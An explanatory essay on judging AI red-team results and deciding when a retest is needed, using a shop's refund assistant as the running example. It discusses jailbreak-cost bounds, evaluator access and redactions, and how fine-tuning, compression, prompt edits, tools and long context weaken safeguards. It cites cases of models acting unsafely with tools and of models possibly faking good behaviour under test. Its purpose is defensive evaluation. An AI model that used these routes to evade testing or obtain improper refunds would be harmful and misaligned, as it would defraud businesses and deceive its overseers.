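FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 seems too high for an attacker who screens candidates. In the $0.10 example, setting W to 3 means going through 333 candidates. If nearly all of them fail the screen, the attacker makes about eight attempts on each and spends $267. An attacker who gives every candidate the full 103 attempts spends $3,433. Screening should therefore lower the bound about thirteenfold, yet FAR.AI gives the same figure with the eight-request screen and with no screen. It appears to be the bound for an attacker who doesn't screen. By the published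 formula, the bound with screening would be nearer $1,100, assuming that almost every candidate fails the screen.

### An average, not a minimum

Timm and colleagues' explanation of the entry is too strong, even for an attacker who doesn't screen. They say with 95% confidence that anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, if one exists, "will have to spend at least $14.2k". But the rule of three bounds the average cost of finding a jailbreak, and a lucky attacker can pay much less than the average.

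If the average cost is M and attempts are independent, the chance of success by the time an attacker has spent x is 1 − e^(−x/M). When x equals M, this is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. With an average of exactly $14,200, the chances are:

| Amount spent | Chance of having found a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| $730 | 5% |
| $7,100 | 39% |
| $9,840 | 50% |
| $14,200 | 63% |
| $42,500 | 95% |

If the true average cost is $14,200, the bound itself, nearly two thirds of attackers would succeed for less than this supposed minimum, and one in twenty would succeed for about $730 or less. The announcement more cautiously estimates that an attacker "would likely need to spend more than $14,000", but at the same average only 37% of attackers would. It would be correct to say that if the average cost had been below $14,200, FAR.AI's search would have found a jailbreak at least 95% of the time. The true average could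 be far higher, and there may be no jailbreak to find.

The claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" has a related weakness, because it compares an average for one model with a bound for another. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing the rule of three with other methods in this way can make comparisons incoherent. It is fairer to compare the $14,200 bound with FAR.AI's estimates for an attacker who doesn't screen. Those estimates run from $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5, so the bound is 15 to 20 times as high. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in cyber, the estimate is $6,200, so the bound is little more than twice as high. The ranking itself is reliable, since finding 18 jailbreaks in one model and none in another with the same 1,000 variants is very unlikely to be luck.

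### Near-duplicates and other assumptions

All these bounds assume independent attempts, but attacks built on the same idea tend to fail together. FAR.AI's random variants share 23 core strategies. In the extreme case, a model's safeguards block either every variant of a strategy or none. The search would then count as 23 trials instead of 1,000, and the upper bound would be 12% of strategies instead of 0.3% of variants.

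FAR.AI's correction for near-duplicates measures how much the successful attacks overlap. It divides the number of techniques two attacks share by the number they use between them, ignoring any technique that every candidate uses. For example, an attack using techniques A, B and C and another using A, B and D share two out of four, an overlap of 0.5. For k equally promising attacks, the effective number of distinct ones is k² divided by the sum of all the overlaps, including each attack's overlap of 1 with itself. Four attacks that all overlap by half count as 16/(4 + 12 × 0.5), or 1.6 attacks. The estimated cost then rises by a factor of 4/1.6, or 2.5.

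This correction doesn't quite fit the attacker in the model. An attacker who draws at random from a pool where 20 out of 1,000 candidates work will need about 50 draws to find one that works, whether or not the 20 resemble one another. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might not contain that family of attacks. It also compares only successful attacks, so when a test finds none, it can't account for similarity among a thousand failed attempts.

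The discovery rate may not be stable either. Testers find problems faster as they learn how the assistant works and more slowly as they run out of ideas, and a newly published trick could suddenly raise everyone's rate.

The testers must also search as real attackers would. Littlewood and Strigini say that ordinary software tests must likewise use cases that are statistically representative of real use. They add that nobody can yet work out a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Professional testers might spend days on elaborate deceptions and never try to return a gift bought with a voucher, which a regular customer could happen to do.

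The shop can check for some of this by sorting the testers' logs by idea. If the testers spent 200 of their 300 hours on variations of the lost-parcel story, they spent only 100 on everything else, so the upper bound for routes of any other kind is one per 33 hours.

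## What a pass leaves open, and how to decide on it

After 300 clean hours, the shop knows that version 14 has few routes of the kinds its testers looked for, but it knows much less about routes nobody thought to look for. A larger budget would pay for more searching but would still leave some attacks untried. No pass can therefore show that a system has no exploitable route, so the shop has to decide whether to launch without that assurance.

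### Attacks that nobody tried

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks were less than 0.002% of the possible combinations of its techniques. Even a test of every combination would be complete only until somebody invented a new technique. Many of the techniques are optional in an attack, so one more of that kind could roughly double the number of combinations.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. According to Timm and colleagues, these can work particularly well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two newest models with clean results. FAR.AI calls its test a "Minimal Standard", meaning that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

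Participants in Anthropic's bounty on its two-stage system found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote that doesn't say how many hours the experts spent, so readers can't tell whether they succeeded because they had more time, better tools or more skill.

However, five attacks in the bounty had worked on most of the eight questions, a warning that anyone looking only for universal jailbreaks would have missed. The experts' success is a good reason to treat the second clean bounty, on Anthropic's later system, with some caution. It isn't direct evidence against that system, which is a different version.

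### Schneier's case against contests

Security specialists doubted this kind of evidence long before chatbots. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter on cryptography, called contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security". In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL offered a prize to the first person to recover an encrypted message. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly. Schneier made three main objections to such contests, and a paid, logged test addresses them to different degrees.

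Paying wages answers most of his complaint about incentives. He calculated that, at $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of an expert's time, which is too little even to read through the code, and the expert may earn nothing. The shop's testers earn their wages whether or not they succeed. His objection would apply in full if the shop had relied on prizes alone.

Schneier also complained that nobody controls the work. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may all try the same things, or may not be competent. The shop's logs show how many hours went into each idea, and its coordinator can redirect people while paid hours remain. Logs are less useful for judging competence, because they don't show the better ideas a more skilled tester would have had.

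Schneier's complaint about unfair rules applies to the shop almost unchanged. The sponsor of a contest decides what the attackers know and what counts as winning, and so does the shop. Under its pass mark, a route that works 14 times out of 20 counts as a failed attack. Schneier published the complete design of Twofish, his own team's cipher, and offered $10,000 for the best criticism of any kind. The shop can partly follow this example by sharing its system instructions and reporting every finding, whether or not it meets the mark. But it still needs a mark, because it has to make a decision at the end.

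Schneier imagines offering $10,000 to anyone who can steal a book from his house. A burglar might forge the deeds and take the house instead, or look around and come back when there is something more valuable to steal. The shop's exclusions leave the first kind of attack untested, for example one that uses a stolen staff password. Its logs give some protection against the second because they record every route a tester tries, but they don't record an idea that a tester keeps for later and never types in.

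In Schneier's view, ciphers earn trust through the amount of analysis they receive, and the best have had years or decades of it. That is a reason to report a red team's hours and methods along with its verdict. But analysis can build up over decades only if the system stays the same, and the refund assistant normally changes every week.

### When repeated testing covers everything

Testing and repairing again and again can do more than a single search. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that it eventually closes every attack in a finite set, under three conditions:

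- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least some fixed chance e of discovery.
- The owner repairs each discovered attack before the next round, and the repair works.
- Later changes never undo earlier protection.

The proof is short. A given attack escapes one round with a probability of at most 1 − e, so it escapes t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − e)^t. The chance that at least one of N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

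chance that any attack remains after t rounds ≤ N × (1 − e)^t

To bring this down to 5%, it is enough to run ln(N/0.05)/e rounds. For 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, that is ln(20,000)/0.05 = 198.1, or 199 whole rounds. (This formula uses a slight approximation. Solving the inequality directly gives 194.)

| Attacks in the set | Chance of finding each one per round | Rounds for 95% confidence |
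|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 337 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,981 |

Multiplying the number of attacks by a thousand adds only 138 rounds, but making them ten times as hard to find multiplies the number of rounds by ten. At $35,000 a round, the price of one test of version 14, 199 rounds would cost the shop nearly $7 million. If an attack needs a skill the testers lack, e is zero and the guarantee fails.

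Broader repairs can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose each round turns up one of 1,000 attacks at random. Repairing all of them one at a time takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 20 families of 50, and each repair closes a whole family, the average drops to 72. So the shop's engineers should look for the weakness behind a successful message rather than just block its wording.

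The guarantee of complete coverage fails when the set of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when a system gains new tools or accepts longer conversations. Suppose the assistant has ten open attack routes. Each week the shop closes the oldest, and a new feature opens another. Every route closes within ten weeks, yet the assistant always has ten open routes. Majumdar and Chavan prove more generally that, under similar conditions, repeated testing eventually closes each attack, but that there may never be a day when all of them are closed.

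### Vassilev's result on fixed guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of NIST argues, more pessimistically, that any fixed set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which, roughly, any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer can print this prompt". For any n, this is true of infinitely many harmful prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them when n is large. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find that prompt and print it. That program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement. So when n is large, the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt.

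It is hard to see how this leads to a jailbreak. A filter can block a message without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocked everything would let no harmful prompt through, though nobody would want to use it. Vassilev asserts, but doesn't prove, the step from unprovable statements to prompts that evade the guardrails. The conclusion may still be right for useful systems, but the better evidence for it is that language is ambiguous and attackers keep succeeding.

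Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's conclusion but point out that it applies only to defences that stay fixed. Every version of a system could have a gap even if no particular gap lasted. The advice in both papers is much the same, since Vassilev also recommends searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails to cover them.

### From absence to cost

An owner can live with an exploitable route if using it doesn't pay. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model a race between an owner and an attacker to find a weakness. If the owner finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, the income lasts until the owner repairs it. The attacker stays away when

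m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the owner finds such weaknesses, and μ is the rate at which the owner stops an attack that has begun. The attacker earns v per day from an open route. One unit of effort costs c and gives a discovery rate of r per day.

Suppose a thief could earn $400 a day from a refund route, and $1,000 of effort buys about a 1% chance per day of finding one. The right-hand side is 400 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.004. If the shop takes 100 days on average to find a route and five days to stop a theft, the left-hand side is 1/100 × 1/5 = 0.002, which is smaller, so the attack is profitable. If the shop stopped thefts in two and a half days, the left-hand side would be 0.004 and the profit would disappear without any extra testing.

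The model assumes attackers know how quickly the owner reacts, which a refund thief probably wouldn't know. Majumdar and Chavan chose illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to data on real attacks. Still, the example gives the shop a reason to spend some of its money on noticing thefts.

### Turning hours of attack into an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues treat the same problem in more detail. They imagine a developer who writes a safety case, a structured argument that supports one main claim with smaller claims and evidence. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of risk.

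The evidence starts with effort curves. Each red team member works through a set of harmful requests, and that person's curve shows how many the model has answered after each hour. Answers score between 0 and 1, depending on how close they come to the help a model without safeguards would give. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

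It then treats the safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs two extra months to get past the safeguards. Somebody who works for three months then gets only as far as a person with an unguarded assistant gets in one. In symbols,

P_guarded(t + E) = P_unguarded(t)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time spent on useful work, and E is the time spent evading safeguards to get the help which that work requires. The invented figures below show how the developer gets from there to a risk estimate.

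| Months before giving up | People per year | Success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 6 | 10 | 5% | 30% | 15% |

Multiplying each chance by the number of people gives 0.8 successes a year with no assistant, 7.2 with an unguarded assistant and 2.1 with a guarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds 1.3 successes a year. If each success did $1 million of damage, the added risk would be $1.3 million a year. The developer compares this figure with its threshold.

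The main claim also depends on these premises:

- The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along the one path to harm that the developer has studied.
- The evaluations overstate the risk, if anything. For example, the requests are representative, the red team is more capable than the novices, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- The risk estimate for the coming month is below the threshold.
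- If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.
- The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

The red team keeps testing after launch. Its members can search for months, follow social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still had a lot of work to do. A one-month deadline was therefore soon enough.

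The shop couldn't wait that long, because a thief who has found a way to get improper refunds can use it the same afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving harms as an open question. The shop needs a switch that sends every refund to a member of staff, and someone on duty who is allowed to use the switch.

### The weak inputs

Most of the numbers in the risk estimate are expert opinions about how many people will make an attempt, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. Nobody has a reliable count of the people willing to work on an attempt for six months, yet ten more of them a year would raise the added risk in the example from 1.3 to 2.3 successes.

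Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can set them so that they overstate the risk. One assumption is that a fixed number of people make an attempt each year, which would be wrong if the assistant led more people to try. Another is that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when attackers share their methods. In the simulation, a published jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although the publicity might well attract more. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, as they acknowledge.

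The effort curves come from real attacks, but they are least informative when the safeguards work best. If nobody gets a request answered, every curve stays at zero and the developer has no slope to extrapolate. It then has to rely on a bound calculated from the hours searched, which requires assumptions about skill and independence.

Several premises also rest on expert judgement. One is that the model's good behaviour isn't just a response to being tested. This rests partly on a judgement that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, so a developer would need to examine the question again for each newer model.

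Choosing the most cautious value for every input can make an evaluation too conservative, which Clymer and colleagues warn risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. The shop would probably find the list of premises more useful than the risk figure. It can check whether its testers were skilled enough and whether the fraud filter is still on, but it has no good way to estimate how many thieves might turn up next year.

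### Accept, accept with conditions, or reject

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that launches only if its risk estimate is below a threshold. The shop can also use its pass mark to answer yes or no, but it allows itself a third answer.

If any route meets the mark, the shop rejects the version, repairs it and tests the new one. If no route meets the mark, the shop accepts the version when the partial successes would do little harm, and accepts it with conditions when the test has exposed a risk that a specific, checkable measure could contain. The shop may always reject a version that passed, but it may not use conditions to accept one that failed, because that would amount to moving the mark after seeing the results.

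Suppose the best route against version 14 worked in 11 of 20 trials, four short of the mark. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 32% to 77%, so the route could be as reliable as those the mark is meant to catch. If an account locks after three attempts, a thief would get an average of 1.65 refunds per account at the observed rate, worth up to $330 at the assistant's limit of $200 per order. Replacement accounts cost $10 each, so the theft would be profitable.

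The shop therefore accepts version 14 on three conditions. Staff must approve every refund of the kind obtained through this route until a repaired version passes its own test. The payment system must stop automatic refunds for the day once they reach $2,000. The manager on duty must be able to switch off automatic refunds within 15 minutes, and the shop tests this before launch.

The daily limit is the most valuable of these because it also caps losses from methods of theft that nobody has thought of. If the shop took three days to notice a theft, it would lose at most $6,000, provided the limit worked. All three measures act after the assistant has made its decision, so they can't make it approve more refunds. They could delay honest customers, and the shop has to check how often that happens.

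A named person is responsible for each condition, and the acceptance lapses if any condition is no longer met. The head of fraud prevention signs the decision, rather than the manager who has promised a launch date.

### Who may publish the result

A published pass means less if the owner could have suppressed a failure. Two AI companies recently set terms for outside evaluators who work on their premises. These evaluators assess wider risks, such as whether a model deceives its developers, and don't apply a pass mark. But any owner who hires outsiders has to settle the same questions about publication.

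Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. It doesn't release everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

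A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assignments are short. Transluce has six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research has four months.

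NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the project. Without it, an evaluator who saw only half of what it asked for might have to publish a clean result without mentioning what it didn't see.

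Redactions can mislead even when every remaining sentence is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's reporting on how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

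METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, addresses this problem in one sentence near the top. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they learn whether the redacted material would have changed the verdict, and the companies keep that material confidential.

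The shop copies this. It may redact how a route works until the contract lets testers describe it, but not the hours, the number of routes, their scores or the decision. The outside fraud examiner adds a sentence on whether any redaction matters to the conclusion.

### The acceptance record for version 14

The shop's record fits on a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 14 in the website chat, as listed in the inventory. On launch day, the model name and file hashes matched |
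| Harm | A refund that breaks the policy of 2 March or contradicts the order records |
| Attackers to withstand | Two or three people who sell refund tricks, with $5,000 and three months of evenings |
| Red team | Ten testers with at least those skills, older accounts, and access to the system instructions |
| Effort | 300 paid hours, of which 241 show chat activity; $35,400 of the $60,000 budget |
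| Coverage | 160 ideas. Variations on the lost-parcel story took up 200 of the 300 hours |
| Pass mark | The assistant fails if any route obtains an unauthorised refund in at least 15 of 20 trials |
| Result | No route met the mark. The two best scored 11 and 6, and ten others scored 4 or fewer |
| What this supports | If finding a route that meets the mark took these testers less than 100 hours on average, they would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one |
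| Not tested | The phone app, stolen staff passwords, the payment company, leaks of customer data, mistaken refunds to honest customers, and false ratings |
| Decision | Accept, with staff approval for one kind of refund, a daily limit of $2,000 and a working off switch |
| Redactions | How the partial routes work. The examiner states that this doesn't affect the conclusion |
| End of validity | After 90 days, or sooner if a condition lapses, somebody finds a route that meets the mark, or anything in the inventory changes |

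The $35,400 consists of $30,000 in wages, $5,000 for computing and grading, and two $200 awards for the best partial routes. The remaining $24,600 is available for testing later versions.

The shop may need that money soon. The inventory lists the weekly tuning as paused, so restarting it would count as a change, and the record would no longer be valid. If the shop resumes its usual schedule after the launch, the record will cover the assistant for about a week.

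## Changes to the model, safeguards or deployment that undo a result

As written, the record for version 14 lapses as soon as anything in the inventory changes. That rule is safe but impractical, because correcting a spelling mistake in the system instructions would require another $35,000 test. It also ignores events outside the inventory, such as somebody posting a new refund trick online. The shop therefore amends the rule so that any change leads to a review of the record, but only a material change, meaning one that could make a premise of the record false, leads to a new test.

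### Checking the premises one at a time

The reviewer writes down exactly what will change, then checks each premise in the record to see whether the change could make it false. If it could, the shop retests that premise before the change goes live.

| Premise of the record | Changes that could make it false | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant responds to requests as version 14 did | New weights, instructions or reasoning level | Repeat known attacks and search for new ones |
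| The filters and account locks stop what they stopped in the test | A looser threshold, or a new model behind an old filter | Attempts close to the threshold |
| The testers could reach everything that customers can reach | A new tool, a phone app, a longer memory | A search of the new part |
| Attackers have $5,000, three months of evenings and public information | Larger payouts, cheaper tools, a published trick | More hours, or the new trick |
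| The policy of 2 March defines an unauthorised refund | A new refund policy | Grade the old attempts again under the new policy |
| The daily limit, staff approval and off switch work | A change at the payment company | Try each of them |

A single change can affect several premises. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. A refund on day 20 was allowed during the test but would now count as a failure, so the shop grades the testers' logs again. But those logs come from an assistant that was given the old policy, so the shop also needs to test the new version with some refund requests from days 15 to 30.

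The reviewer has to decide whether a change could make a premise false. This is a low bar, and a reviewer who doesn't know should answer yes. Majumdar and Chavan similarly say, in their work on repeated testing, that keeping earlier protection through an update needs its own justification. They point out that an attack can stay in a company's test database even after the defence has started failing against it again, so storing the attack helps only if somebody runs it.

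A partial test covers only the premises in doubt, while a full test repeats the whole acceptance test. Choosing between them requires some idea of what each kind of change tends to do.

### A new model

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Timm and colleagues found ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found a similar or greater number in Grok 4.5. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer model.

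The conditions differed slightly, as the tests took place two weeks apart and Grok 4.5 could give much longer answers. But the shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, so it probably doesn't explain the result. An upgrade can evidently improve one part of a test result and worsen another. Grok 4.5 was therefore worth another look for a buyer who had rejected Grok 4.3 over biology, but not for one worried about explosives.

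Google's Gemma models show a similar pattern over four generations. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a program that evolves attacks against each model and keeps a varied collection of the best. The share of attacks in the final collection that produced harmful answers was 21% for Gemma 1, 19% for Gemma 2, 34% for Gemma 3 and 12% for Gemma 4. The weak spots also changed, with the success rate for cybercrime falling from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, but the rate for misinformation was still 53% on Gemma 4.

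Mitra also replayed each collection of attacks on the other Gemma generations. Attacks evolved against other Gemma models succeeded on Gemma 3 only about 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 34% for attacks evolved against Gemma 3 itself. An owner who moved to Gemma 3 and only replayed old attacks would have got a reassuring result on the family's weakest model. The evidence is limited, since Mitra ran the search only three times per model and a larger grader confirmed just 34 of the 46 answers the original grader had called harmful. But Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run.

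More encouragingly, *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were mostly lower on the newer models. But these methods were fixed, and Mitra's replays suggest that a new model can resist old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

Newer models don't always behave better when no one is attacking them, either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, most clearly in Grok (by 23 percentage points) and GPT (by 15 points). A buyer therefore can't assume that an earlier pass still holds just because the new model is a later version.

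### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little more on examples of a particular task or style. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on a few examples designed for the purpose could undo a model's safety training. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports weaker refusals in two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, after fine-tuning on data such as school mathematics problems.

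Later work gives a more mixed picture. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the data. Fine-tuning the seven main models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions made by adjusting only a few weights. Mathematics and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although mathematics weakened one model's refusals by 23 to 35 points. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than adjusting a few.

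Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets details such as the order of the examples. The share of harmful requests answered typically differed by 5 percentage points between the three runs, and by as much as 26. So even if the shop repeated tuning run 14 with the same data, it could get an assistant with different weaknesses.

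Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found less lasting damage. They trained four models for five passes through each dataset. Safety generally worsened in the first pass or two and then recovered. Both of their larger models ended about as harmful as they began, and only the smallest became more harmful on average. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Cao and colleagues trained for a single pass (200 steps on 1,600 examples), and four of the five datasets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used were tasks with checkable answers, which mostly did little harm in Cao and colleagues' study.

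Vishnubhotla and colleagues also show how an automated grader's results can be misleading after a model is changed. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer every prompt with a single letter, including requests for harmful advice. The grader labeled many of those letters unsafe. A company that saw these scores might reject a version as dangerous when the actual problem was that its answers no longer made sense.

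### Compression

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with quantised copies, which used four bits per weight instead of sixteen. The quantised copy of one Llama model complied with 35% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45%, but it also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. A quantised Qwen model was more likely to continue a harmful answer once the researchers had written its opening words. The third model showed no significant change. Another four-bit format left both affected models much as they were, so an owner can't predict the effect of quantisation from the number of bits.

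Compressing a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests even when it still writes well, so a check of writing quality alone can miss the change. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a small Llama model whose quality score rose by more than 8 points. Milder compression, at five bits or more, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. All these models were small by current standards, and larger ones may tolerate compression better.

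### New system instructions

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code around Grok, its chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed the update for adding outdated instructions to those Grok received, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

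xAI then experimented with the instructions to find which lines were responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces its list. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. In xAI's explanation, which Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes, these lines led Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" for the sake of an engaging reply.

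This is the company's own account. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also edited Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to assume that media sources were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of the two edits. Both were edits to instructions, though, and xAI didn't replace Grok 3 with Grok 4 until 9 July, after the incident.

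The lines on tone and engagement look harmless, so a reviewer checking for dangerous content might well have approved them. The shop could make the same mistake by telling its assistant to match the customer's mood, since a dishonest customer can also act upset about a parcel. A hash of the instruction file might also have missed the Grok change, because other code can add text after the file loads. The shop should compare the full instructions that reach the model.

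*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that instructions that make an assistant more helpful mainly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If the shop tells its assistant to be more generous, it should therefore expect more improper refunds as well as more legitimate ones.

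Instructions can also interact with each other. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) measured how many threats two Gemini models detected under neutral and security-minded wording. A security-minded request raised Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate from 53% to 67% when the system instructions were neutral, but lowered it from 98.5% to 86% when they were also security-minded. Testing each edit separately would have missed this drop, so the shop should test the combination it plans to launch.

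### Altered filter thresholds

Making a filter stricter requires little retesting. If the shop blocks payouts with a fraud score above 0.70 instead of 0.80, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, so the shop only has to check that honest customers can still get refunds.

If the shop raises the threshold to 0.90, it can use the testers' logs to choose which attempts to repeat. Suppose 30 of them scored between 0.80 and 0.90. The old filter stopped those payments and the new one wouldn't, so the shop repeats those 30 first. It should also pay for a few hours of new attempts, because testers probably gave up early on ideas that the filter kept blocking.

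Changing a model can weaken a filter even if the filter's threshold stays the same. Some filters, including part of Anthropic's latest system, read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Cao and colleagues built simple detectors like these on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. Where fine-tuning had weakened refusals, a detector that read the model's state just before it began to answer missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, while one that read the end of the customer's request missed at most 3%. The first detector still scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, so a new threshold would have largely repaired it. An owner who changes the model should recheck any filter that depends on it.

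### New tools and permissions

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has the tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five models on matching requests, with one version for plain conversation and another for a setting with tools such as wire transfers and changes to student grades. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in conversation, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe action in the version with tools. That version also mentioned the tools in its wording, so access alone may not explain the whole gap. Safety reminders in the system instructions narrowed the gap for every model, from 37% to 11% for one Llama model, but didn't close it.

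*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that violations rose from none to as many as 85% when the model was given tools and the prompts stayed the same. Part of that rise is inevitable, since a model without tools can't carry out a forbidden operation, but the same prompts had produced refusals when the model could only reply in text. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), models refused fewer harmful requests even when the added tools could only look things up on Wikipedia or the web.

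The refund assistant already has a payment tool, so its test covered that risk. Suppose the shop now lets the assistant change delivery addresses. A thief might redirect a parcel and then report it lost, and no tester could have tried this on version 14.

### Longer context and reasoning level

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, including earlier messages and documents. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks surrounded by increasing amounts of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Grok 4 Fast's rate fell sharply from about 80%, to 10% according to the paper's abstract but to about half its starting level according to the results section. This didn't make Grok 4 Fast more dangerous in that test, because by then it could no longer complete even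 harmless tasks.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests whose harmful aim they had to infer. Across 15 models, the share of safe responses fell from 55% with no extra text to 42% at 64,000 tokens. When the request stated the harmful aim openly, the share fell only from 100% to 95%. A test that used only openly harmful requests would therefore have shown little effect from the added text.

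More reasoning usually helps. At 64,000 tokens, one OpenAI model gave safe responses 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. But *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that turning reasoning on made another model, Qwen-Flash, easier to hijack in nearly all the scenarios tested. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complex tasks, including an attacker's. The shop therefore can't assume that it is safe to turn reasoning up or down.

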